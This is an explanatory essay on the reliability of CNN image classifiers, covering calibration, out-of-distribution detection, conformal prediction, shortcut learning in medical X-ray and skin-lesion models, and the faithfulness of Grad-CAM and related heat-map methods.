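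Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so these figures imply that the score for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the score for "boxer". Even if the network divided all its scores by ten, which would make most of its ordinary answers too vague to be useful, "airliner" would still be about 100 times as probable as "boxer".

Adversarial images are very unlikely to arise by accident, because someone has to calculate which tiny change to each pixel will raise the score of the wrong class. They matter most where someone has a reason to deceive the system.

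### Confidence far from the training data

CNNs can be overconfident about unfamiliar images even when no attacker has altered them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from convolutions, ReLU and pooling become arbitrarily confident when an input moves far enough away in almost any direction.

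The proof relies on the simplicity of the network's components. As long as no ReLU switches between passing a number on and outputting zero, and max pooling keeps picking the same positions, each class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into finitely many regions, with fixed weights and constants in each. As all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing number α, the input changes region finitely many times and then stays in one, where each score changes at a constant rate.

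Suppose that in this last region the scores of two classes are 2α + 1 and α + 3. The difference is α − 2, so the confidence in the first class is 0.5 at α = 2, 0.95 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 12. The confidence approaches 1 even though the input looks less and less like the training data. It fails to approach 1 only if the two highest scores rise at exactly the same rate, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

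The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also tested random noise images on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied each image by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, typically about 8, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of these images.

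The same network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, none of which belonged to any of its ten classes, so the drop in confidence gave some warning, but not much. Hein and colleagues then trained a version on noise images as well, pushing it to score all classes equally on them. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, and its error on CIFAR-10 did not increase. The extra training did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show different things, and confidence there stayed at 0.76.

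Changing the network's design can remove the problem the theorem describes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably constructed extra class comes to dominate the original classes as an input moves away from the data.

### Correcting the confidence

Engineers can improve the warnings without working out what happens inside the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before softmax. Engineers choose T to minimise the log loss on labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's accuracy stays the same because the scaling doesn't change the order of the classes.

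| Network | Test images | ECE before | ECE after | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110-layer residual network | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | Guo and colleagues |
| 50-layer residual network | CUB birds | 9.19% | 1.85% | Guo and colleagues |
| 152-layer residual network | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | Guo and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |

Newer methods do even better. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, 41 of them with image classifiers. On the image tasks with several classes, a method with more adjustable parameters than temperature scaling beat close to 95% of its competitors, while the uncorrected network beat fewer than 20%.

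Ensembles take more computing because engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and average their outputs. If three networks give "cat" 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that ensembles improved calibration whichever other correction they used (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

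Their study concerned distribution shift, in which the images in use differ from those in training. A hospital might buy a new mammography scanner, for example, or a laboratory might stain its tissue slides differently. Temperature scaling works less well under shift because engineers choose T using images from before the change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, reports one case in which cloud raised the ECE to 0.400 and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. An ECE of 0.40 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 40 percentage points on average.

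Hekler and colleagues found that correcting ConvNeXt's confidence with temperature scaling improved its calibration on new ImageNet-style photographs but worsened it on photographs chosen because they had fooled an earlier CNN. Roschewitz and colleagues had the most success with single networks when they added a few unrelated texture images to those used for calibration. But methods that improved calibration on images unlike the training data often worsened it on familiar images.

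### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration cannot help with an object that is missing from the list of labels, because every possible answer is wrong. Engineers can add a detector, a separate test that flags such images. Some detectors use only the network's scores and flag an image if the highest score is low. Others flag an image if its activations in one of the last layers are far from those of every training image. The second method requires reading activations from inside the network, but nobody has to know what they represent.

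Researchers usually set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors this way on 655 unfamiliar images. With a 50-layer residual network, the best detector accepted 80.2% of them. With the very large DINOv3 transformer, the best accepted 64.4%, and every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51%. These are best-case figures, because an engineer would not know in advance which of the 21 detectors would do best.

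However, the images are unusually difficult. They come from ImageNet itself, where people had mistakenly given them one of the 1,000 labels. For example, they had labeled a Denison barb, a small striped fish, as an "electric ray". For one strong classifier, the best detector accepted 3.8 times as many of these images as of those in an earlier benchmark. Detectors work much better when the unfamiliar objects look less like familiar ones.

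Better detectors may not close the gap. *CORE* (2026) points out that detectors based only on scores miss any unfamiliar image that the network classifies confidently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on activations also make errors that cannot be removed, because unusual activations are not the same as an unfamiliar image. For example, a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs does not need a feature that distinguishes dogs from foxes, so its activations for a fox may look just like those for a dog.

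### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs only the network's outputs and some labelled images that were not used in training. Suppose a user has nine such images and wants the set to contain the correct label at least 80% of the time.

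1. Run the network on the nine images and note the probability it gives to each correct label. Say these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score for how badly the correct label fits: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Add one to the number of images and take 80% of the result, which gives 8. The eighth-smallest score, 0.70, is the threshold.
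4. For a new image, include every label whose score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the network gives a new image 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for fox and 0.15 for dog, the set is {cat, fox}. If it gives cat 0.92, the set is {cat}. A large set is a warning, and the labels in it are the ones still in question.

If the new image is drawn in the same way as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. For eight of those ranks, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with 80% probability. This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the network is, though a poor network needs larger sets.

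The 80% is an average over images, so the set might contain the correct label for 95% of easy images and only 40% of hard ones. A variant called adaptive prediction sets tries to even this out by scoring each label with the total probability of all labels at least as likely. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock and colleagues) explains that small amounts of probability on unlikely classes add up and can make the sets much larger. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes another interpretable classifier, which has prediction sets built into its design.

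The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image could have swapped places with any of the nine without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a new camera takes blurrier pictures, and the network gives the correct label less than 0.30 for half of them, the sets will contain the correct label only half the time, and the user will not find out without labelling some of the new pictures. An altered image also breaks the assumption. With the threshold above, the set for the altered photograph of the dog and cat would be {airliner}.

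### How many errors come with a warning?

A system can also abstain on the images where its confidence is lowest and pass them to a person. This directly tests whether low confidence warns of errors, because it shows how many of the errors are among those images. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for such methods, reports results for an ensemble of three transformers on ImageNet. The ensemble was wrong on about 18% of all images. When it abstained on the 20% with the lowest confidence, it was wrong on 8.5% of the rest.

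Out of 100 images, there were about 18 errors. About 7 were among the 80 images the ensemble answered and 11 were among the 20 it declined to answer, so roughly three-fifths of the errors came with a warning. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the ensemble could answer only 68% of the images. CNNs may do somewhat better or worse, but these figures suggest that most errors on ordinary photographs come with a warning, though a substantial minority do not.

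The complaint is much stronger for images that differ from the training data. A deliberately altered photograph can make a network give a wrong answer with near-certain confidence, and detectors for unfamiliar objects miss most of those that closely resemble familiar ones. The usual corrections may also stop working under distribution shift. Errors caused by shortcuts are particularly hard to catch with any of these methods, because if the test images contain the same misleading cue as the training images, the network can be accurate, confident and well calibrated on all of them.

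## What goes wrong when nobody can see how a CNN decides?

Engineers usually test a CNN on images set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. A high score shows that the network can predict the labels in that collection, but it may do so using a shortcut, a cue other than the thing the label names that doesn't predict the label where people later use the model. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) calls shortcuts "particularly insidious" because a random split is likely to put them in the test images too.

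### How a shortcut passes the test

Suppose a hospital collects 2,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A pale patch in the lung appears in 80% of the pneumonia X-rays and 20% of the others. Most of the pneumonia patients are on a ward where technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each X-ray, so the marker appears in 95% of the pneumonia X-rays and 5% of the others. At a second hospital, half the patients again have pneumonia, but technicians put the same marker in every X-ray.

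| Rule | Accuracy on a random test split | Accuracy at the second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia if there is a pale patch | 80% | 80% |
| Pneumonia if there is a marker | 95% | 50% |

A developer who compared the two rules on the random split would choose the worse one. A network that learned both cues would do no better. If the cues are otherwise unrelated, the marker gives odds of 19 to 1 and the patch only 4 to 1, so the network would follow the marker whenever they disagree.

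Good calibration at the first hospital would not help either. A network that relied on the marker would still report 95% confidence at the second hospital, where half its answers would be wrong.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real case much like this one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a CNN on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in total.

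The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance as the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals together and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The AUC was also lower at each training hospital taken alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled collection but only 20% of the rest. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled collection, but it can't separate patients from the same hospital.

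Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) makes the general point that a network can encode a misleading cue without relying on it.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues built training collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia was equally common overall in each collection, but they varied how unevenly the cases fell between the hospitals:

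| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to attribute to chance.

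Testing on outside data exposed this fault. Heat maps then helped to explain how a CNN could recognise a hospital, by highlighting metal tokens that technicians place near the corner of the picture. But the tokens were only part of the explanation, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The researchers noticed another cue only when they looked through the images. Two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with light and dark reversed and with distinctive text. A CNN told the departments apart without error.

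### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained CNNs on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from NIH. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

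The network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected a network trained on the Spanish images to do better, since the positive and negative ones came from the same region. But the second network's AUC fell further, from 0.995 on images from its own sources to 0.70 on images from the first network's sources.

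The performance gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Some infected patients may therefore have had normal-looking lungs, which could have explained the gap.

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers looked for the shortcuts after seeing performance drop. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. To test whether the markers mattered, they swapped them between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the network's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19,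 which suggests the network used the patient's position.

### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures.

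| Images | Benign moles wrongly flagged | Melanomas found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| With ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the images. This comparison revealed the fault, and heat maps also linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, but did not show this. Cropping may also have helped in other ways, since the cropped images produced fewer false alarms than images that never had ink.

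Rulers can cause the same problem. Physician's Weekly summarises a study in which four kinds of scale bar cut the share of benign lesions that a CNN correctly cleared to between 0% and 43.9%. These false alarms lead to unnecessary worry and perhaps surgery, but a shortcut can also make a model miss a cancer. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes training images in which sticking plasters appeared mostly beside benign lesions, so models learned to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

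### One disease as a shortcut for another

Researchers are still finding shortcuts in newer systems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used image-generating software to add a single disease to real chest X-rays. Radiologists checked 800 of the edited images and judged 93% realistic. The researchers then ran edited images through several publicly available X-ray models.

Adding one disease generally raised the scores for the others. Even in the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the typical score for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of the rise may be justified, because the software often enlarged the heart as well, and some of these diseases occur together. But the scores also changed for unrelated diseases. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia.

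External testing might have missed this fault, because very sick patients in most hospitals have several diseases at once. Cooke and colleagues found it by changing one thing in an image and watching the output.

### When the average hides the worst cases

A CNN can also fail on a group of patients that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

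A radiologist reviewed the errors of a CNN trained on the NIH images to detect pneumothorax and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a treatment for the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

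The same study examined a CNN for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall detection rate. People are also more likely to need help with subtle fractures than with obvious ones.

Developers can report results separately for each group, but they need to know which groups to look for. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check relies on recorded attributes, such as age or sex, and misses failures caused by unrecorded image features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by clustering images by their activations near the end of the network. In the pneumothorax images, this produced one cluster with few errors, where 84% of cases had drains,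 and one with many errors, where 17% did. The method failed to separate the known groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

Comparing a model with a simple rule can also show how little the model adds. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples. AI models predicted molecular features of tumours from microscope images, and for some tasks they scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested them within a single group, such as high-grade breast cancers.

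### Does testing or inspection find these faults?

Rudin cites the pneumonia study as an argument for interpretability. She says the network was picking up on the word "portable" in the X-rays, and that this would never have gone unnoticed if the researchers had used an interpretable model, or even an explained black box. Zech and colleagues instead recommend testing on images from a varied group of outside hospitals, which can reveal such biases.

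Rudin claims more than the study showed. Zech and colleagues mention text indicating a portable scanner as one of the features that distinguished the two departments. They say a pneumonia network could learn to use portable scanners as a cue, but they did not show that theirs had.

The cases give more support to testing as the way to discover that something is wrong:

| Fault | How researchers found it | What helped to identify the cue |
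| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia scores depended on the hospital | Outside data | Varying the pneumonia rates, heat maps and looking through the images |
| COVID-19 scores depended on markers and position | Outside data | Heat maps, then edited images |
| Melanoma scores depended on ink | Photographs with and without ink | The same photographs and heat maps |
| Pneumothorax network missed cases without drains | A radiologist's review of errors | Separate results with and without drains |
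| One disease raised the scores for others | Edited X-rays | The same X-rays |

None of these discoveries began with a heat map or required understanding the network's internal calculations. But the researchers didn't start by inspecting an interpretable model, so these cases can't show whether doing so would have led to the discoveries sooner. Rudin's claim is most plausible for a cue that people can point to, such as a metal token. If a model showed that it had matched the corner of an X-ray with the corner of a training image, a radiologist would probably object.

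Heat maps are less likely to expose shortcuts that are spread over the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts for COVID-19. A heat map that highlighted the lungs would look reassuring even if the network was responding to their contrast. Rudin similarly argues that heat maps in general show which part of an image matters but not how the network uses it. This weakens the suggestion that an explained model would have been enough.

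Outside testing, however, misses any shortcut that also works at the new site. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains, so a network that relied on seeing the drains might do equally well elsewhere and still miss the condition in untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex in both the American and the Spanish images. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and pass the outside test. They therefore recommend using explanation methods as well as outside data.

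Outside testing should therefore come first, because it can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. The next step has to be a search for cues that the hospitals share, and a radiologist who reads through the errors may help with that search as much as a heat map does.

### What opacity adds to the harm

Opacity does not create shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a smaller CNN and a simple linear classifier on fixed image features, and both lost about as much performance on outside images as the larger CNN. The shortcuts came from how people had collected the data, and a fully transparent model trained on the same images could have learned them too.

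Opacity makes the fault slower to find. If a model used a short list of named inputs, a reviewer could question one called "hospital" before anyone used the model, but a CNN's pixels have no such names. The skin-lesion CNN had learned from more than 120,000 images and was already on the European market when researchers published the effect of ink. Nobody knows how many patients such faults have harmed, and some of the affected systems may never have reached a clinic. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI* reports DeGrave's view that doctors, who relied on laboratory tests, were unlikely to have used the COVID-19 models.

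A CNN that relies on the wrong cue is also harder to fix. An engineer can delete the input called "hospital" from a linear model and refit the rest. In a CNN, the same information may be spread over millions of weights and most of the image, so covering the metal token would not remove it. Engineers usually have to change the images instead, so they need to know what the cue is. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023), for example, describes systems whose developers left out all images with chest drains.

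Such repairs can work, but they may introduce new faults. Cooke and colleagues retrained a model with their edited X-rays, and its AUC on outside data rose for five of the six diseases. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the retrained model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Protserov and colleagues had partial success with a transformer that marks where a surgeon can safely cut. The model tended to follow the surgeon's instruments, so they pasted pictures of instruments at random places in the training images. This made its predictions more consistent when the instruments moved, but only by 4 percentage points on average.

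People affected by an opaque model's decision also can't dispute the reasons for it, because they can't see them. A patient whose mole gets a high melanoma score can ask for a biopsy, which may show the score was wrong. But if the patient knew the score depended on ink on the skin, a second photograph without the ink might make the biopsy unnecessary.

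## Can heat maps explain a CNN at no cost in accuracy?

Heat maps helped researchers identify several shortcuts, such as the metal tokens on chest X-rays. Making a heat map does not alter the network, so a faithful one would explain the network without reducing its accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues claim roughly this for Grad-CAM, which they developed from an older method that did reduce accuracy.

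### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the older method, class activation mapping (CAM), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It needs a network with a simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network replaces each feature map with the average of its values, a step known as global average pooling. A single fully connected layer then computes each class score from these averages:

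score = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight for the class in question. The order of averaging and weighting makes no difference, so one can first add up the weighted maps position by position:

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

This grid is the heat map. Its average is the class score (apart from any bias), so each number shows how much its position adds to or subtracts from the score.

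VGG-16 has no such weights. Its feature maps pass through three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so the effect of one position depends on the values at all the others. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and one final layer. They then trained the new network further on ImageNet. They altered two other CNNs in a similar way, with these effects on top-1 error:

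| Network | Original | Altered for CAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet, with two extra convolutional layers after the change | 42.6% | 44.9% |

For VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues report that this change raised the classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. CAM therefore reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points, depending on whose baseline one uses. In a shorter paper on Grad-CAM, they present CAM as a recent example of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

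The other rows make that reading less certain. AlexNet lost 8.5 points, but two extra convolutional layers recovered most of them. Much of the loss therefore came from removing layers rather than from averaging the maps. GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling, so CAM works on it without any change. But its last feature maps are only 7 by 7, and Zhou and colleagues removed several layers to get sharper maps of 14 by 14, which lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

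### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM needs no alterations because it estimates the missing weights from gradients. The gradient at one position of a feature map is the rate at which the class score changes when the value there rises slightly. For a chosen class, the method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network, and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the score of the class before softmax.
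2. Calculate the gradient of the score at every position of every map.
3. Average the gradients over each map. This average, αₖ, becomes the weight of the map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative numbers with zero.

In symbols, with y for the score and Z for the number of positions in a map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class, which often belong to other objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the method's error at locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. For VGG-16, the heat map is a 14-by-14 grid. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the image, each number covers a blurred patch about 16 pixels wide.

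Grad-CAM gives the same heat map as CAM on a network that ends in global average pooling. If map k has Z values, raising one of them by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, and so is its average, which Grad-CAM uses as the map's weight. This differs from CAM's weight, wₖ, only by the constant factor 1/Z, which disappears when the software rescales the heat map for display.

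For example, suppose there are two 2-by-2 maps, and the weights for "cat" are 2 for the first map and −1 for the second.

```
Map 1      Map 2      Weighted sum     After ReLU
4  0       0  2        2.0  -0.5       2  0
2  0       0  4        1.0  -1.0       1  0
```

Both maps have an average of 1.5, so the score is (2 × 1.5) − (1 × 1.5) = 1.5. The gradients are 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −1/4 = −0.25 everywhere in the second. The top left position gets (0.5 × 4) − (0.25 × 0) = 2, and the bottom right gets (0.5 × 0) − (0.25 × 4) = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. CAM would give 8, −2, 4 and −4, four times the weighted sums before the ReLU. The heat map shows that the evidence for a cat is on the left, and the top left counts for twice as much as the bottom left.

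Selvaraju and colleagues write that Grad-CAM explains existing networks without altering them, "thus avoiding the interpretability vs. accuracy tradeoff". Grad-CAM did leave VGG-16 unaltered, and the network's error stayed at 30.38%. The maps were also about as good as CAM's at locating objects. Grad-CAM's error was lower than CAM's when only the network's first answer counted (56.51% against 57.20%) and higher when its first five answers counted (46.41% against 45.14%). Whether Grad-CAM avoids the trade-off depends on how well its maps explain the network.

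### The evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in two studies with people. This method multiplies the heat map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces a score back to individual pixels. The combination shows details such as the stripes on a cat.

The first study used photographs that contained two kinds of object, with a visualization made for one of them. It asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which object the visualization showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would have given about 50%.

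The second study tested whether explanations help people trust the better network. Fifty-four workers compared pictures explaining the predictions of VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could therefore identify the better network from the explanations, but Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect.

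Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by covering one patch of a photograph at a time and recording how much the class score changed. They then checked whether the patches that changed the score most were also the brightest in the heat map. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but all four correlations are weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself, because a photograph with a blank patch is unlike the images the network was trained on.

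Their most persuasive example is a classifier they trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was right only 82% of the time on a test set with a better balance of men and women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers looked at the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network was right 90% of the time. Its heat maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

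Here an explanation led to higher accuracy. The heat maps only had to suggest a cue that the researchers could check by counting, so they did not have to be exact. A list of the errors might also have suggested this cue, since the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

Selvaraju and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for the altered photograph that VGG-16 labelled an airliner. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, which they count as robustness. But the network had given both animals almost no probability, so a clear heat map for a class does not mean that the network gave the class even a modest probability.

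They also acknowledge a second trade-off, between faithfulness and interpretability. A more faithful picture is typically harder to read, and a completely faithful one might have to describe the whole network.

### Where, but not how

Rudin objects that heat maps do not show how a network uses a region, and this objection applies even to a faithful map. For example, in a photograph of a Siberian husky, the heat map of the evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the heat map of the evidence for a transverse flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes both the method and the network look better than they are.

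Grad-CAM separates classes that are in different places, as with the dog and the cat, but this does not help with a single animal. If a network has to decide between a husky and a malamute, the maps for both breeds will probably cover the dog, and the user will not learn whether the network based its decision on the eyes, the fur or the snow behind it.

### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

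In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat-map methods in two ways. First they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map after each step. Then they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Neither altered network can classify new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

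| Method | What it shows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How the score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by average gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradients, with negative values removed at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient times input | Each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value | Mixed |
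| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the change in each pixel | Mixed |

With Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values kept the outline of the object, but positive and negative values changed places. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the small bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. Multiplying by the pixels copies the image into the map, so the map looks sensible even when the gradients are noise.

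Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people who expect a network to rely on the bird may accept the bird's outline as an explanation.

The results cast doubt on the studies with people, which used Guided Grad-CAM, but not on Grad-CAM itself. In the trust study, workers also preferred VGG-16 when they saw only Guided Backpropagation's pictures, which hardly depend on training, so they may have been reacting to the two networks' different architectures rather than to anything the networks had learned.

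### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A heat map can depend on the CNN's weights and still be wrong. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to give it a single weight, but a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this averaging discards the differences between positions.

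The two feature maps from the earlier example can show the result. This time, a fully connected layer replaces global average pooling and uses these weights:

```
Weights for map 1    Weights for map 2    True contributions
2  0                 0 -1                 8 -2
0  0                 0  0                 0  0
```

The score is 8 − 2 = 6, and the bottom row contributes nothing because all its weights are zero. But the average weights are still 0.5 and −0.25, so Grad-CAM produces the same heat map as before, with a 1 in the bottom left, a position the network ignores. Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps. It gives the true contributions in this example, and they prove that it always does for networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

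Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem on a realistic network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built a version of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine of the fourteen rows of each final feature map to the rest of the network, so nothing in the bottom 24% of an image could affect the output. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was still 66.5%, compared with 71.5% without this restriction.

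They then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. For each heat map, they divided its strength in the strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score about 49%.

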